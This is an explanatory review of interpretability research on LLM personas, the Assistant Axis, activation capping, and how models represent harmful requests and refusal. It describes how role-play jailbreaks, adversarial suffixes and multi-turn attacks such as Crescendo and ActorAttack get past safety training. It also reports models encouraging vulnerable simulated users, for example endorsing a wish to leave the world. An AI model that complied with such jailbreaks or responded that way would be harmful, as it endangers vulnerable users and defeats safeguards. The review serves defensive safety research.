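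The axis is less confounded with harm than one that compared the assistant only with villains, because the questions didn't ask for dangerous help and the roles included angels as well as demons. The difference between the two groups in their share of harmful examples, $\Delta$, should therefore be small. It's probably not zero, since a saboteur is likely to express more harmful opinions than the assistant.

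Writing style is harder to rule out. The axis may partly measure how theatrical the text is, because the assistant writes plain expository prose, unlike bards and ghosts. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the assistant, both models produced mystical, poetic prose regardless of the assigned role.

Steering by smaller amounts did change the models' identity. Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles, such as debugger or lawyer, in which they normally still call themselves an AI, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Qwen, playing an economist, normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After steering away from the assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human past, Gemma tended to take on non-human identities, and Llama did both equally often. Steering along the axis therefore changes the persona, which is a basic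 requirement for a causal test of separability.

### The axis before assistant training and in other languages

Much of the axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has only been pretrained, the role-play responses that the chat version had written and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Since both models read the same text, this shows that the base model represents differences between characters in a similar way, but not that it would play those characters itself.

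A steering experiment gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". With steering towards the assistant, more completions described the speaker as a therapist or consultant, and fewer gave the speaker a religious purpose. Completions about the speaker's character mentioned agreeable traits, such as friendliness, more often. Apparently, the base models already contained a contrast between helpful professionals and other characters, and later training linked it to being an AI. This fits the Persona Selection Model, which holds that post-training selects and refines a character from pretraining.

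A second team reproduced the axis in Qwen3 32B using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*). Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. The direction therefore doesn't depend on the full list of 275 roles.

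The assistant axis depends on the language used to extract it. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and extracted an axis from each. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Noise can explain only a little of the difference from English. The axes from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886, and a standard correction for noise in both languages raises the Swahili–English cosine only to about 0.41. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations and no human checked them, so translation quality may explain some of the difference.

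Yoo and colleagues also found that the axis was closer to the English one in languages with more text on the web. The default assistant's score on the English axis was also higher in those languages, and lowest in the languages with the least text. They suggest that the model is already nearer to role-playing in the languages with the least text, which might help explain why it is easier to jailbreak (manipulate into giving harmful help) in them.

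Another of their results makes that explanation less convincing. When told to play a character, the model did so fully in 82 percent of responses in the languages with the most text, but in only 38 percent in those with the least. If a low score on the English axis meant that the model was readier to play roles, we'd expect the opposite. The low scores could instead reflect the language itself. The English axis would then mix role with language, and we would learn little about persona by comparing scores across languages.

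### Drift during conversations

A model can also move away from the assistant without being told to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three target models stayed near the assistant while helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it when simulated users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

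The data indicate that the model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written, rather than on a gradual drift. Using a numerical summary of each user message, Lu and colleagues could predict between 53 and 77 percent of the variance in the next response's position, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the response had moved since the previous turn. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular authorial voice moved it away. The model could still drift steadily if the user's messages became steadily more emotional.

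Some of these movements have nothing to do with harm. For example, the score falls when a user asks for rougher, more ironic writing and the model adopts another voice. But in some conversations the model did respond harmfully. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen denied that the user was losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These responses were harmful because they encouraged a vulnerable person. Neither user had asked for dangerous instructions, so a representation of harmful requests might not capture this kind of harm.

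Coding may not keep a model in role indefinitely. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a frontier model's "helpful programming assistant" persona does not last through long agentic coding sessions, in which the model uses tools over hours of debugging. Lu and colleagues' finding that coding kept models in role is compatible with this, because their conversations ended after 15 turns. Lu and colleagues also tested no frontier models and no models trained for extended reasoning.

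### Harm after a change of role

To test whether leaving the assistant role leads to harm, Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked it one of ten unrelated questions, which made 2,750 openings. In the second, they asked a harmful question, such as how to ensure that a ransomware attack succeeds, and they tried 440 such questions after each opening. For each opening, they compared the first response's position on the axis with the share of second responses that were harmful.

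The farther the first response was from the assistant role, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear fit accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variance.

Most of the remaining variance must come from real differences between the openings that a straight line along the axis doesn't capture. Chance can't explain much of it, because each rate comes from 440 questions, which limits its sampling error to about 2.4 percentage points, and every opening led to the same questions.

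One reason is that the relation is not linear. In these tests, harmful responses very rarely followed responses near the assistant end, but they followed responses far from it at very different rates. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, says in its summary of the research that distant personas enabled harm "sometimes (though not always)".

The other reason is the character itself. The angel and the demon are roughly the same distance from the assistant, so the demon's higher rate of harmful answers must come from some other property of the role. That property may correspond to another direction in persona space. In Qwen, the third component has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end and hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers at the other. Lu and colleagues inspected the roles and tentatively describe this component as running from empathetic to blunt. Predicting harm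 from several components together would show how much of the unexplained variance they account for.

Even the 15 to 27 percent may not be an effect of distance from the assistant. The role prompt stays in the conversation during the second turn and can affect the answer directly. For example, a prompt that describes a ruthless criminal moves the first response along the axis and can also make the model more likely to help with crime. The correlation would then appear even if position on the axis had no influence on the later answer.

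One of Lu and colleagues' case studies separates Qwen's position on the assistant axis from the conversation's history. They told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and its score on the axis fell as it started giving unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research, and the score returned to the assistant's normal range. With the score back in that range, the user asked about obtaining a fake passport. Qwen had consistently answered such questions before, but now it refused in half of the repeated runs.

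### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on the axis itself affects how often it gives harmful answers. They used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply, followed by a harmful question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant reduced that rate significantly, while steering away raised it only slightly.

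Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Qwen with a different jailbreak, across nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with harmful requests in 51.1 percent of cases. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced the rate to 22.9 percent, while somewhat weaker steering away from it raised the rate to 57.7 percent. In both studies the prompt had already assigned a harmful character, which left less room for steering to increase harm. Steering away under a neutral prompt, or under the angel's, would better test whether moving away from the assistant is harmful by itself.

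Constant steering changes every response, including those already in the normal range. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the activation's score along $v$. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for this score. If the threshold is 2, an activation with a score of 3 gives $\min(1,0)=0$ and doesn't change. An activation with a score of −1 gives $\min(-3,0)=-3$, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the score to 2.

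In the earlier two-dimensional example, capping would move the villain's ransomware answer from (−1, 2) to (2, 2), bringing its role score close to the assistant's but leaving its harm score unchanged. If role and harm were perpendicular in this way, capping could reduce harmful behaviour only through later layers that combine the two.

Lu and colleagues tested different thresholds and layer ranges in Qwen and Llama. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of scores in their role-play data, which they say is close to the assistant's average. They applied it at every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With these settings, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60 percent, although the reduction given in Anthropic's summary is roughly 50 percent.

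The cap didn't reduce performance on any of the four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues had selected the settings using the same kinds of test, so the results may be slightly optimistic. None of the benchmarks tests whether a capped model can still play a harmless character when a user wants one. We expect the cap to make role-play worse, because it restricts harmless characters as well as harmful ones.

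A 60 percent reduction from the rates before capping would still leave between 26 and 35 percent of answers harmful, compared with at most 4.5 percent when the models received the same sort of question without a role. Some of the remaining harm may still depend on persona, because capping doesn't fully restore the assistant. In the information broker example, the capped Qwen still took on the role, although it refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The axis is one direction, and characters differ along many others. Lu and colleagues also chose settings that preserved the models' abilities, and a stricter cap might have prevented more harm.

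Capping may have reduced harm because the assistant axis overlaps with directions that control refusal, rather than because of its effect on persona. That overlap needs to be measured separately. Capping along random directions at matched strength would show how much of the reduction is specific to the assistant role.

The cap also depends on the language used to calibrate it. Yoo and colleagues compared the default assistant's average score in 31 languages with the English threshold. Only the English score was above it, so in the other 30 languages the cap would alter ordinary answers from a model that was not playing a role.

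### Directions for "evil" and other traits

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for individual traits such as evil or sycophancy. Like the Assistant Axis, they are differences of means, but they are computed from different kinds of examples, which matters for separability. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A researcher writes one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and the model answers questions under both. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence. The researcher then computes the direction from the response tokens, using only answers that pass on both scores.

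In their example of an evil answer, the model advises a user who has found a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. Both the speaker and the advice are malicious here, whereas both are harmless in the answers that suppress the trait, so the difference between the two groups of answers contains both role and harm.

In the earlier arithmetic, suppose role shifts the activations by 2 units and harm by 1, and every evil answer contains harm but no harmless one does. Then $\Delta$ is 1 and the direction is $2p+q$, which has a cosine of 0.89 with role and 0.45 with harm even though the two are perpendicular. Steering along it changes both. More examples of the same type won't help, because the filter removes the ones that would separate role from harm. For example, a villain who gives an honest recipe for fish stew would get a low score for evil, so the researcher would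 discard the answer. Like the contrast between honest and deceptive personas that Mahadik and Skapars used, an evil vector may be useful for detection but can't show whether role and harm are separable.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these vectors appear during pretraining, using 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character in the third person instead. In one version, a man called Alex intends to cause harm, and the model continues a text about what he would do on finding the wallet. The researchers extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at each checkpoint, then added them to the model to see whether the trait became stronger.

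Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different rates. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

Vectors from these early checkpoints also worked on the finished chat model, although the earliest had cosines of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. This is another case in which directions with a fairly low cosine have similar effects on behaviour. In a second model, Apertus 8B, persona vectors were present at the first available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version of Apertus, so early vectors don't always work on the finished model.

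In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning on example answers weakened the impolite vector's effect, but the evil vector's effect fell only with preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider this consistent with Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, but they measured how well traits could be steered and did not test that separation directly.

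A base model has no trained assistant persona, but it already has a direction that separates a malicious Alex from a harmless one. The model's representation of evil therefore can't be just distance from the assistant along the Assistant Axis. This fits the angel and the demon, which also differ in something other than that distance.

### Good characters induced by prompts and by steering

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harm depends only on the character a model plays or also on how that character is induced. If only the character mattered, a conscientious and agreeable persona should be safe under any method. The researchers defined 25 personas by the Big Five personality traits and induced each one in two separate ways, with a system prompt and by steering. To steer, they computed a direction for every trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences, then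 added the directions for the persona's traits. The models then answered about 380 harmful prompts, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness gave unsafe answers 3.7 percent of the time when induced by a system prompt. This was close to the neutral persona's 3.3 percent, and only one other persona was safer. When Li and colleagues induced the same traits by steering, the rate was 81.8 percent, the highest of any steered persona and above the 66.2 percent for one that combined narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

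This result is less strange when compared with those for the other steered personas, which averaged 61.8 percent. High openness alone reached 81.0 percent. Steering made Llama 3.1 8B much less safe for almost every persona, and the good character was at the top of an already high range. Single-trait results on this model show the same pattern.

| Trait | High, prompted | High, steered | Low, prompted | Low, steered |
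|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 10.5% | 81.0% | 10.8% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 77.2% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 72.3% | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 62.5% |

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for much of the ordering between traits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the conscientiousness direction points away from the refusal direction more than any other trait's does, so adding it should weaken refusal. Neuroticism is the only trait that points towards refusal, and high neuroticism was the safest steered persona.

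It doesn't explain the overall level of unsafe answers. Steering towards low conscientiousness raised unsafe answers from about 3 percent to 29.5 percent, even though it subtracts the same direction and so should have strengthened refusal and made the model safer than it was without steering. Steering towards either end of any of the five traits raised the rate. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in almost any direction, as Luo and colleagues' results would suggest.

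The strength of steering also varied between personas. Li and colleagues added a full-length vector for each trait, so personas with several traits were usually steered more strongly. The ten single-trait personas averaged 52.8 percent unsafe answers, and the 14 with several traits averaged 68.3 percent. But high conscientiousness alone reached 77.2 percent, so the number of vectors can't fully explain the differences between personas.

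Li and colleagues checked whether steering was simply a stronger way of inducing the persona. At a quarter of the original strength, steered personas were on average safer than prompted ones, but the safety ranking of the personas was still nearly reversed between the two methods (rank correlation −0.90). The reported p-value of 0.037 matches a comparison of only five personas, so this is limited evidence. When they matched the two methods for how strongly the persona showed in answers to harmless prompts, the gap for the conscientious and agreeable persona remained, at 3.8 against 81.8 percent. The unsafe answers were coherent and on topic, so the classifier was not misreading garbled text.

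The reversal does not occur in every model. In Gemma 3 27B, the conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 12.3 percent of the time when prompted and 11.5 percent when steered, and the rates for all steered personas were between 9.5 and 11.7 percent. Of two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe answers 60.0 percent of the time when steered towards the good character, compared with 28.8 percent for the neutral baseline, while QwQ 32B showed no clear reversal. By contrast, prompted personas ranked similarly for danger in all four ordinary chat models that Li and colleagues tested, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96.

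Prompting and steering toward the same persona can give different results, and the activations suggest why. At the layers most relevant to safety, Li and colleagues found that two ways of prompting the same persona, with and without example dialogues, produced activations with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.92. Steered and prompted activations had similarities of only 0.11 to 0.20. A steered model can therefore sound conscientious while its internal state is very different from that of a model prompted with a description of a conscientious person. If harm rises after steering, that state may be the cause rather than the persona, so the experiment needs a prompted version of the same persona for comparison.

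## How models encode harmful requests, refusal and harmful answers

A change of persona could make a model more harmful in several ways. The model may no longer represent the request as harmful, it may still do so but fail to refuse, or it may become better at writing harmful text. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the model's representation of harmfulness, its refusals and its harmful output separately.

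### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues distinguished recognition of harm from refusal in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen 2 Instruct 7B. Removing the template tokens after the user's last word lowered the refusal rate for plainly harmful requests from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2, from 98 to 81 percent in Qwen 2 and from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3. The requests were the same, so refusal seems to form partly at the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template.

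The study distinguished harm from refusal by using the unusual cases in which models accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Sorry-Bench, a broad collection of unsafe requests, supplied some of the harmful requests. XSTest, a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, supplied the harmless ones. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "strangle" options for profit, although a strangle is an ordinary options trade.

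At each layer $l$, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations on refused harmful requests and on accepted harmless ones. They then scored each exception by which average it was closer to:

$$s^{l}(h)=\cos\left(h,\mu^{l}_{\text{refused harmful}}\right)-\cos\left(h,\mu^{l}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

If activations group by harm, accepted harmful requests should score above zero and refused harmless ones below it. If they group by refusal, the signs should be reversed.

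In all three models, the exceptions grouped mostly by harm at the instruction's last token, but by refusal at the template's last token. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of exception grouped by harm only at the instruction's last token.

Activations at the earlier token are unlikely to reflect only violent vocabulary, since the XSTest questions contain such vocabulary and still clustered with harmless requests. The harmful requests that the models accepted may be milder than the ones they refused, which could help explain why the accepted ones are close to harmless requests at the later token. But mildness would also move them toward harmless requests at the earlier token, where they clustered with the refused ones.

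To compare the two properties request by request, the study averaged such scores over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{l}_{\text{inst}},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}}\right)-\cos\left(h^{l}_{\text{inst}},\mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\left(h^{l}_{\text{post}},\mu^{l}_{\text{refuse}}\right)-\cos\left(h^{l}_{\text{post}},\mu^{l}_{\text{accept}}\right)\right]$$

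The first formula uses activations and averages from the instruction's last token, and the second uses those from the template's last token. Suppose a model has two layers, and a request's activations have cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 with the harmful and harmless averages at one layer, and 0.75 and 0.71 at the other. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so their mean, $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$, is 0.07 and the request counts as harmful. Subtracting the cosines cancels much of the offset that all activations share.

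Zhao and colleagues call these scores the model's "beliefs" about harmfulness and refusal, although each is only a position relative to two averages. In Llama 2, the two scores were correlated when the model behaved as intended. But harmless requests that it wrongly refused still had clearly negative harm scores, and many harmful requests that it accepted had positive ones. A request's harm score therefore can't be inferred from whether the model refused it.

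The scores also differ between kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to make a model comply) and ready-made jailbreak templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some of these cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the harm score negative as well, so they seem to act at an earlier step. Zhao and colleagues used the harm score to build a detector called Latent Guard.

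They then fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed. At the template's last token, they computed the direction from accepted harmless requests to harmful requests that the fine-tuned models now accepted. Adding this direction to harmless requests still caused refusals, though somewhat fewer after more fine-tuning. Since the models refused neither group, activations at this token must contain more than whether the model will refuse.

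### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues used difference of means to compute a harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 percent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 percent. In Llama 2 and Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model uses recognised harm when deciding whether to refuse, but that this signal alone is not always enough to make it refuse.

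Ordinary refusals can't establish that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different concepts, because both push the model toward refusing. The cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues call this low because the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.57 with refused requests and −0.14 with accepted ones. But those figures compare a direction with activations, not with another direction. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero under a simple baseline of random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The two directions also come from different tokens, and Llorente-Saguer's results show that even two methods of finding a direction for the same concept can give nearly perpendicular ones. The cosine of 0.1 could therefore reflect either two concepts or two measurements of one concept.

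In the reply inversion test, the two readings predict different answers. After the user's request, the researchers added a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Models normally tend to begin with words like "Certainly" when they comply and with negative words when they refuse, but here an affirmative word means that the request is harmful.

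| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract refusal direction | Tends to move to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

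Adding the harmfulness direction and subtracting the refusal direction both moved the answer to "Certainly". If both directions raised the same internal quantity and differed only in how well they captured it, adding either should make "Certainly" more likely, perhaps by different amounts, whatever their cosine. A single quantity can't explain why the directions have effects of the same sign on ordinary requests but opposite signs on this task. The third row matters because the second row alone would be weak evidence. The model was already answering "No", so a direction with no effect would give the same result.

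The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction only to the instruction tokens, it had almost no effect. Part of the contrast could therefore come from where they added each direction.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues addresses much of this concern. They computed the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at several tokens, then added each resulting direction at the same place, before the question. In Qwen 2 and Llama 3, the direction from the instruction's last token shifted answers to "Certainly" the most.

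A reader of the study's forum summary also objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, so the refusal direction had failed to make the model decline. Zhao and colleagues replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to produce refusal words whose meaning depends on the context. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No". On this account, what they call refusal may be closer to a tendency towards negative replies than to a decision not to help.

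The test needed different wording for different models, because some ignored the added question and answered the original request. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. It shows that recognised harm and refusal can occur separately in such models. The weak effect of harmfulness steering in Llama 2 and Qwen 2 suggests that the link from recognised harm to refusal varies between models.

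### One harm direction or many

A harmfulness direction averages over requests as different as hate speech and tax fraud. When Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category in Qwen 2, the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others. The average for the corresponding refusal directions was 0.89.

The differences affected behaviour. In the reply inversion test, the researchers subtracted various harmfulness directions for requests about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the category's own direction changed the answer to "No" in every case, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed it in only 32 percent of cases, and subtracting the average of all categories' directions changed it in 52 percent. A direction that represents harm in general can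 therefore work rather badly on one particular kind of harm.

Zhao and colleagues found similar refusal directions when they compared only refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found eleven distinct directions, but it also covered refusals for other reasons, such as inability, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about harm. They trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary instructions. The researchers then asked how many dimensions the 55 probe directions needed. Singular value decomposition finds the direction along which a set of vectors has the greatest total squared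 length, then the next, and so on. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount along the $k$th direction, the effective rank is the smallest $m$ that satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_m^2\;\ge\;\tau\left(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_{55}^2\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of the total that the first $m$ directions must hold. With $\tau$ at 0.95, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If the probes had about the same length, a typical probe was within roughly 13 degrees of a single shared direction. The result for Qwen 2 was similar, but only at lower values of $\tau$.

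The shared direction may be due in large part to how Shah and colleagues set up the comparison. Each probe contrasted one kind of harm with ordinary instructions, so it could use any difference between the harmful and ordinary datasets, including phrasing. Suppose the model has 55 distinct features for 55 kinds of harm, and each probe direction is the sum of a common part of length 5 and a distinct part of length 1 that is perpendicular to the common part and to the other distinct parts. The common part then holds 25/26, or 96 percent, of the squared length, and the effective rank is 1 despite the 55 distinct features.

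More than one direction holds the information. Shah and colleagues projected out the direction each probe had learned and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were also accurate, and their directions also lay mostly along one line, though less closely than those of the original probes. A probe finds one of possibly many directions that are good enough for its task.

The probes may also have been poor measures of harm. Their accuracy averaged 90 percent on held-out data from the same datasets but 65 percent on other datasets. The weapons probe gave "the" and "Halifax" scores above 0.9. There were only ten prompts per kind of harm, so it may have learned features of those particular prompts.

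Removing all 55 directions from the model barely changed the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts, which went from 89 to 91 percent. If the model had needed these directions to recognise harm and refuse, that share should have fallen. Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 94 to 50 percent. It is puzzling that Shah and colleagues made answers safer by subtracting their direction, whereas Zhao and colleagues caused refusals by adding a harmfulness direction. Subtracting harmfulness while the model writes might make the text itself less harmful. The two directions may also point opposite ways, since singular value decomposition doesn't fix the sign of a direction.

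Categories of harm also keep some of their differences throughout training. In OLMo 3 7B, seven harm categories form a stable pattern across 39 checkpoints, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. Each category's closeness to a general harm direction is largely settled within the first few thousand steps. Violence and non-violent crime stay close to this direction, while privacy violations stay much farther away. The largest late change comes during fine-tuning on example answers, when privacy violations and hate speech move somewhat closer, but the categories never converge. Some closeness is inevitable because the general direction is an average over the same categories.

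These results suggest that harm has a shared component plus parts specific to each category. The apparent size of the shared component depends on the data. Zhao and colleagues found substantial differences between categories, while Shah and colleagues found that the categories lay almost on a single line, even though both groups drew their categories from the same dataset. Persona could easily interact with one kind of harm and not another, so results from a test using only weapons requests might not apply to privacy.

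### Wording as a rival explanation

At the very start of OLMo's training, when the weights are still random, harm directions already separate held-out harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The model has not learned anything yet, so the separation must come from differences in vocabulary that are preserved even in a random network. When the prompts are better matched, so that the harmless version keeps the structure of the harmful one, the random model is near chance and accuracy rises with training. The finished model therefore seems to have learned something about harm, but high accuracy on an ordinary dataset is poor evidence of this.

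According to a dissenting analysis on an online forum, the refusal direction mostly tracks register, meaning whether a sentence is a command or a statement. The analysis uses sets of four sentences that vary register and danger independently. One set has a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command for a candle, and a plain statement about each object. Across nine models with up to 8 billion parameters, register had about eight times as large an effect as danger on the score along a refusal direction (partial eta squared, a measure of the variance a factor accounts for, was 0.64 for register and 0.08 for danger).

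However, this direction differs from the one Arditi and colleagues found. It comes from pairs of opening phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas theirs comes from harmful and harmless instructions, and they chose it for its effect on refusals. Also, a statement that bombs are explosive devices is not a request, and a direction that represents whether to refuse a request should depend on whether there is one.

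These points don't explain the analysis's second result. A direction computed from pairs of dangerous and harmless commands in the same register still responded overwhelmingly to register. But the method may be at fault. The direction was the first principal component of the differences between the paired commands, and principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If that happened, it removed what the differences had in common, which was the danger. A difference of means would be a better test.

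The reply inversion results would also be hard to explain by register. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to a direct question about harm, and there is no obvious reason why making a request sound more like a command would do that. The analysis still reveals a gap in the evidence, since most safety datasets consist of commands and direct questions. A direction computed from them may work less well when someone describes a dangerous procedure without asking for it.

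### Harm spread over a conversation

A user can also split a harmful goal across several messages that each look fairly innocent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three automated methods for doing this. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches the goal through a network of fictional characters, and X-Teaming plans a strategy and carries it out. GPT-4o wrote the attacker's messages, with at most ten turns per conversation. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

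To find harm directions, Husieva and Alvarez used 100 harmful goals, each paired with a benign one on the same topic. Matching by topic makes a direction less likely to represent, say, chemistry instead of danger. They took one direction from goals stated in a single message and another from the last message of full conversations, then tested both on a separate set of goals.

Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from benign ones as they went on, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack. The researchers suggest that later messages may state the harmful aim more openly. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy generally fell when the model was given only the latest message. It also fell when the researchers merged the entire conversation into one message, so the division into turns seems to matter too.

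Harm directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity to one another. Those from X-Teaming were close to perpendicular to the others and transferred less well. This further suggests that a harm direction depends on the examples used to compute it, even when the underlying goals are the same.

Husieva and Alvarez report that harmfulness was easier to read than refusal in most settings, and that the two directions had low cosine similarity. But their refusal direction represents the outcome of an attack. It compares conversations that ended in a harmful answer with failed attacks, in which the model either refused or gave a useless reply. This distinction is harder than harmful versus benign, because both groups are harmful conversations and the outcome depends on text the model hasn't yet written. Husieva and Alvarez also read the direction at the token that closes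 the user's turn, while Zhao and colleagues used the last token of the template, which comes later and may contain more information about the decision to refuse.

The gap in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that these models represent harm more clearly than refusal. Husieva and Alvarez also conclude that the attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. That fits their data, but comparing harm scores between successful and failed attacks would provide better evidence. If both had equally high scores, suppression could not explain the successes. Their study is correlational, and steering the harm score during a conversation would show whether it affects the outcome.

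### Producing a harmful answer

All these measurements concern how a model represents a request or decides what to do with it. Writing the harmful answer is a different ability, which Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by pruning, or setting selected weights to zero. Weights are the fixed numbers a model learns in training, whereas activations change with every input.

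They first collected harmful answers from versions of the models that no longer refused. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they estimated how much it contributed to those answers:

$$I(W_{ij})=W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by about $-I$, where the score $I$ is the weight times its gradient. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores for removal, but kept any that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

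The selected weights made up 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Removing them from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have this effect. The pruned models returned to refusing even when a jailbreak started their reply with the opening of a harmful answer. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text.

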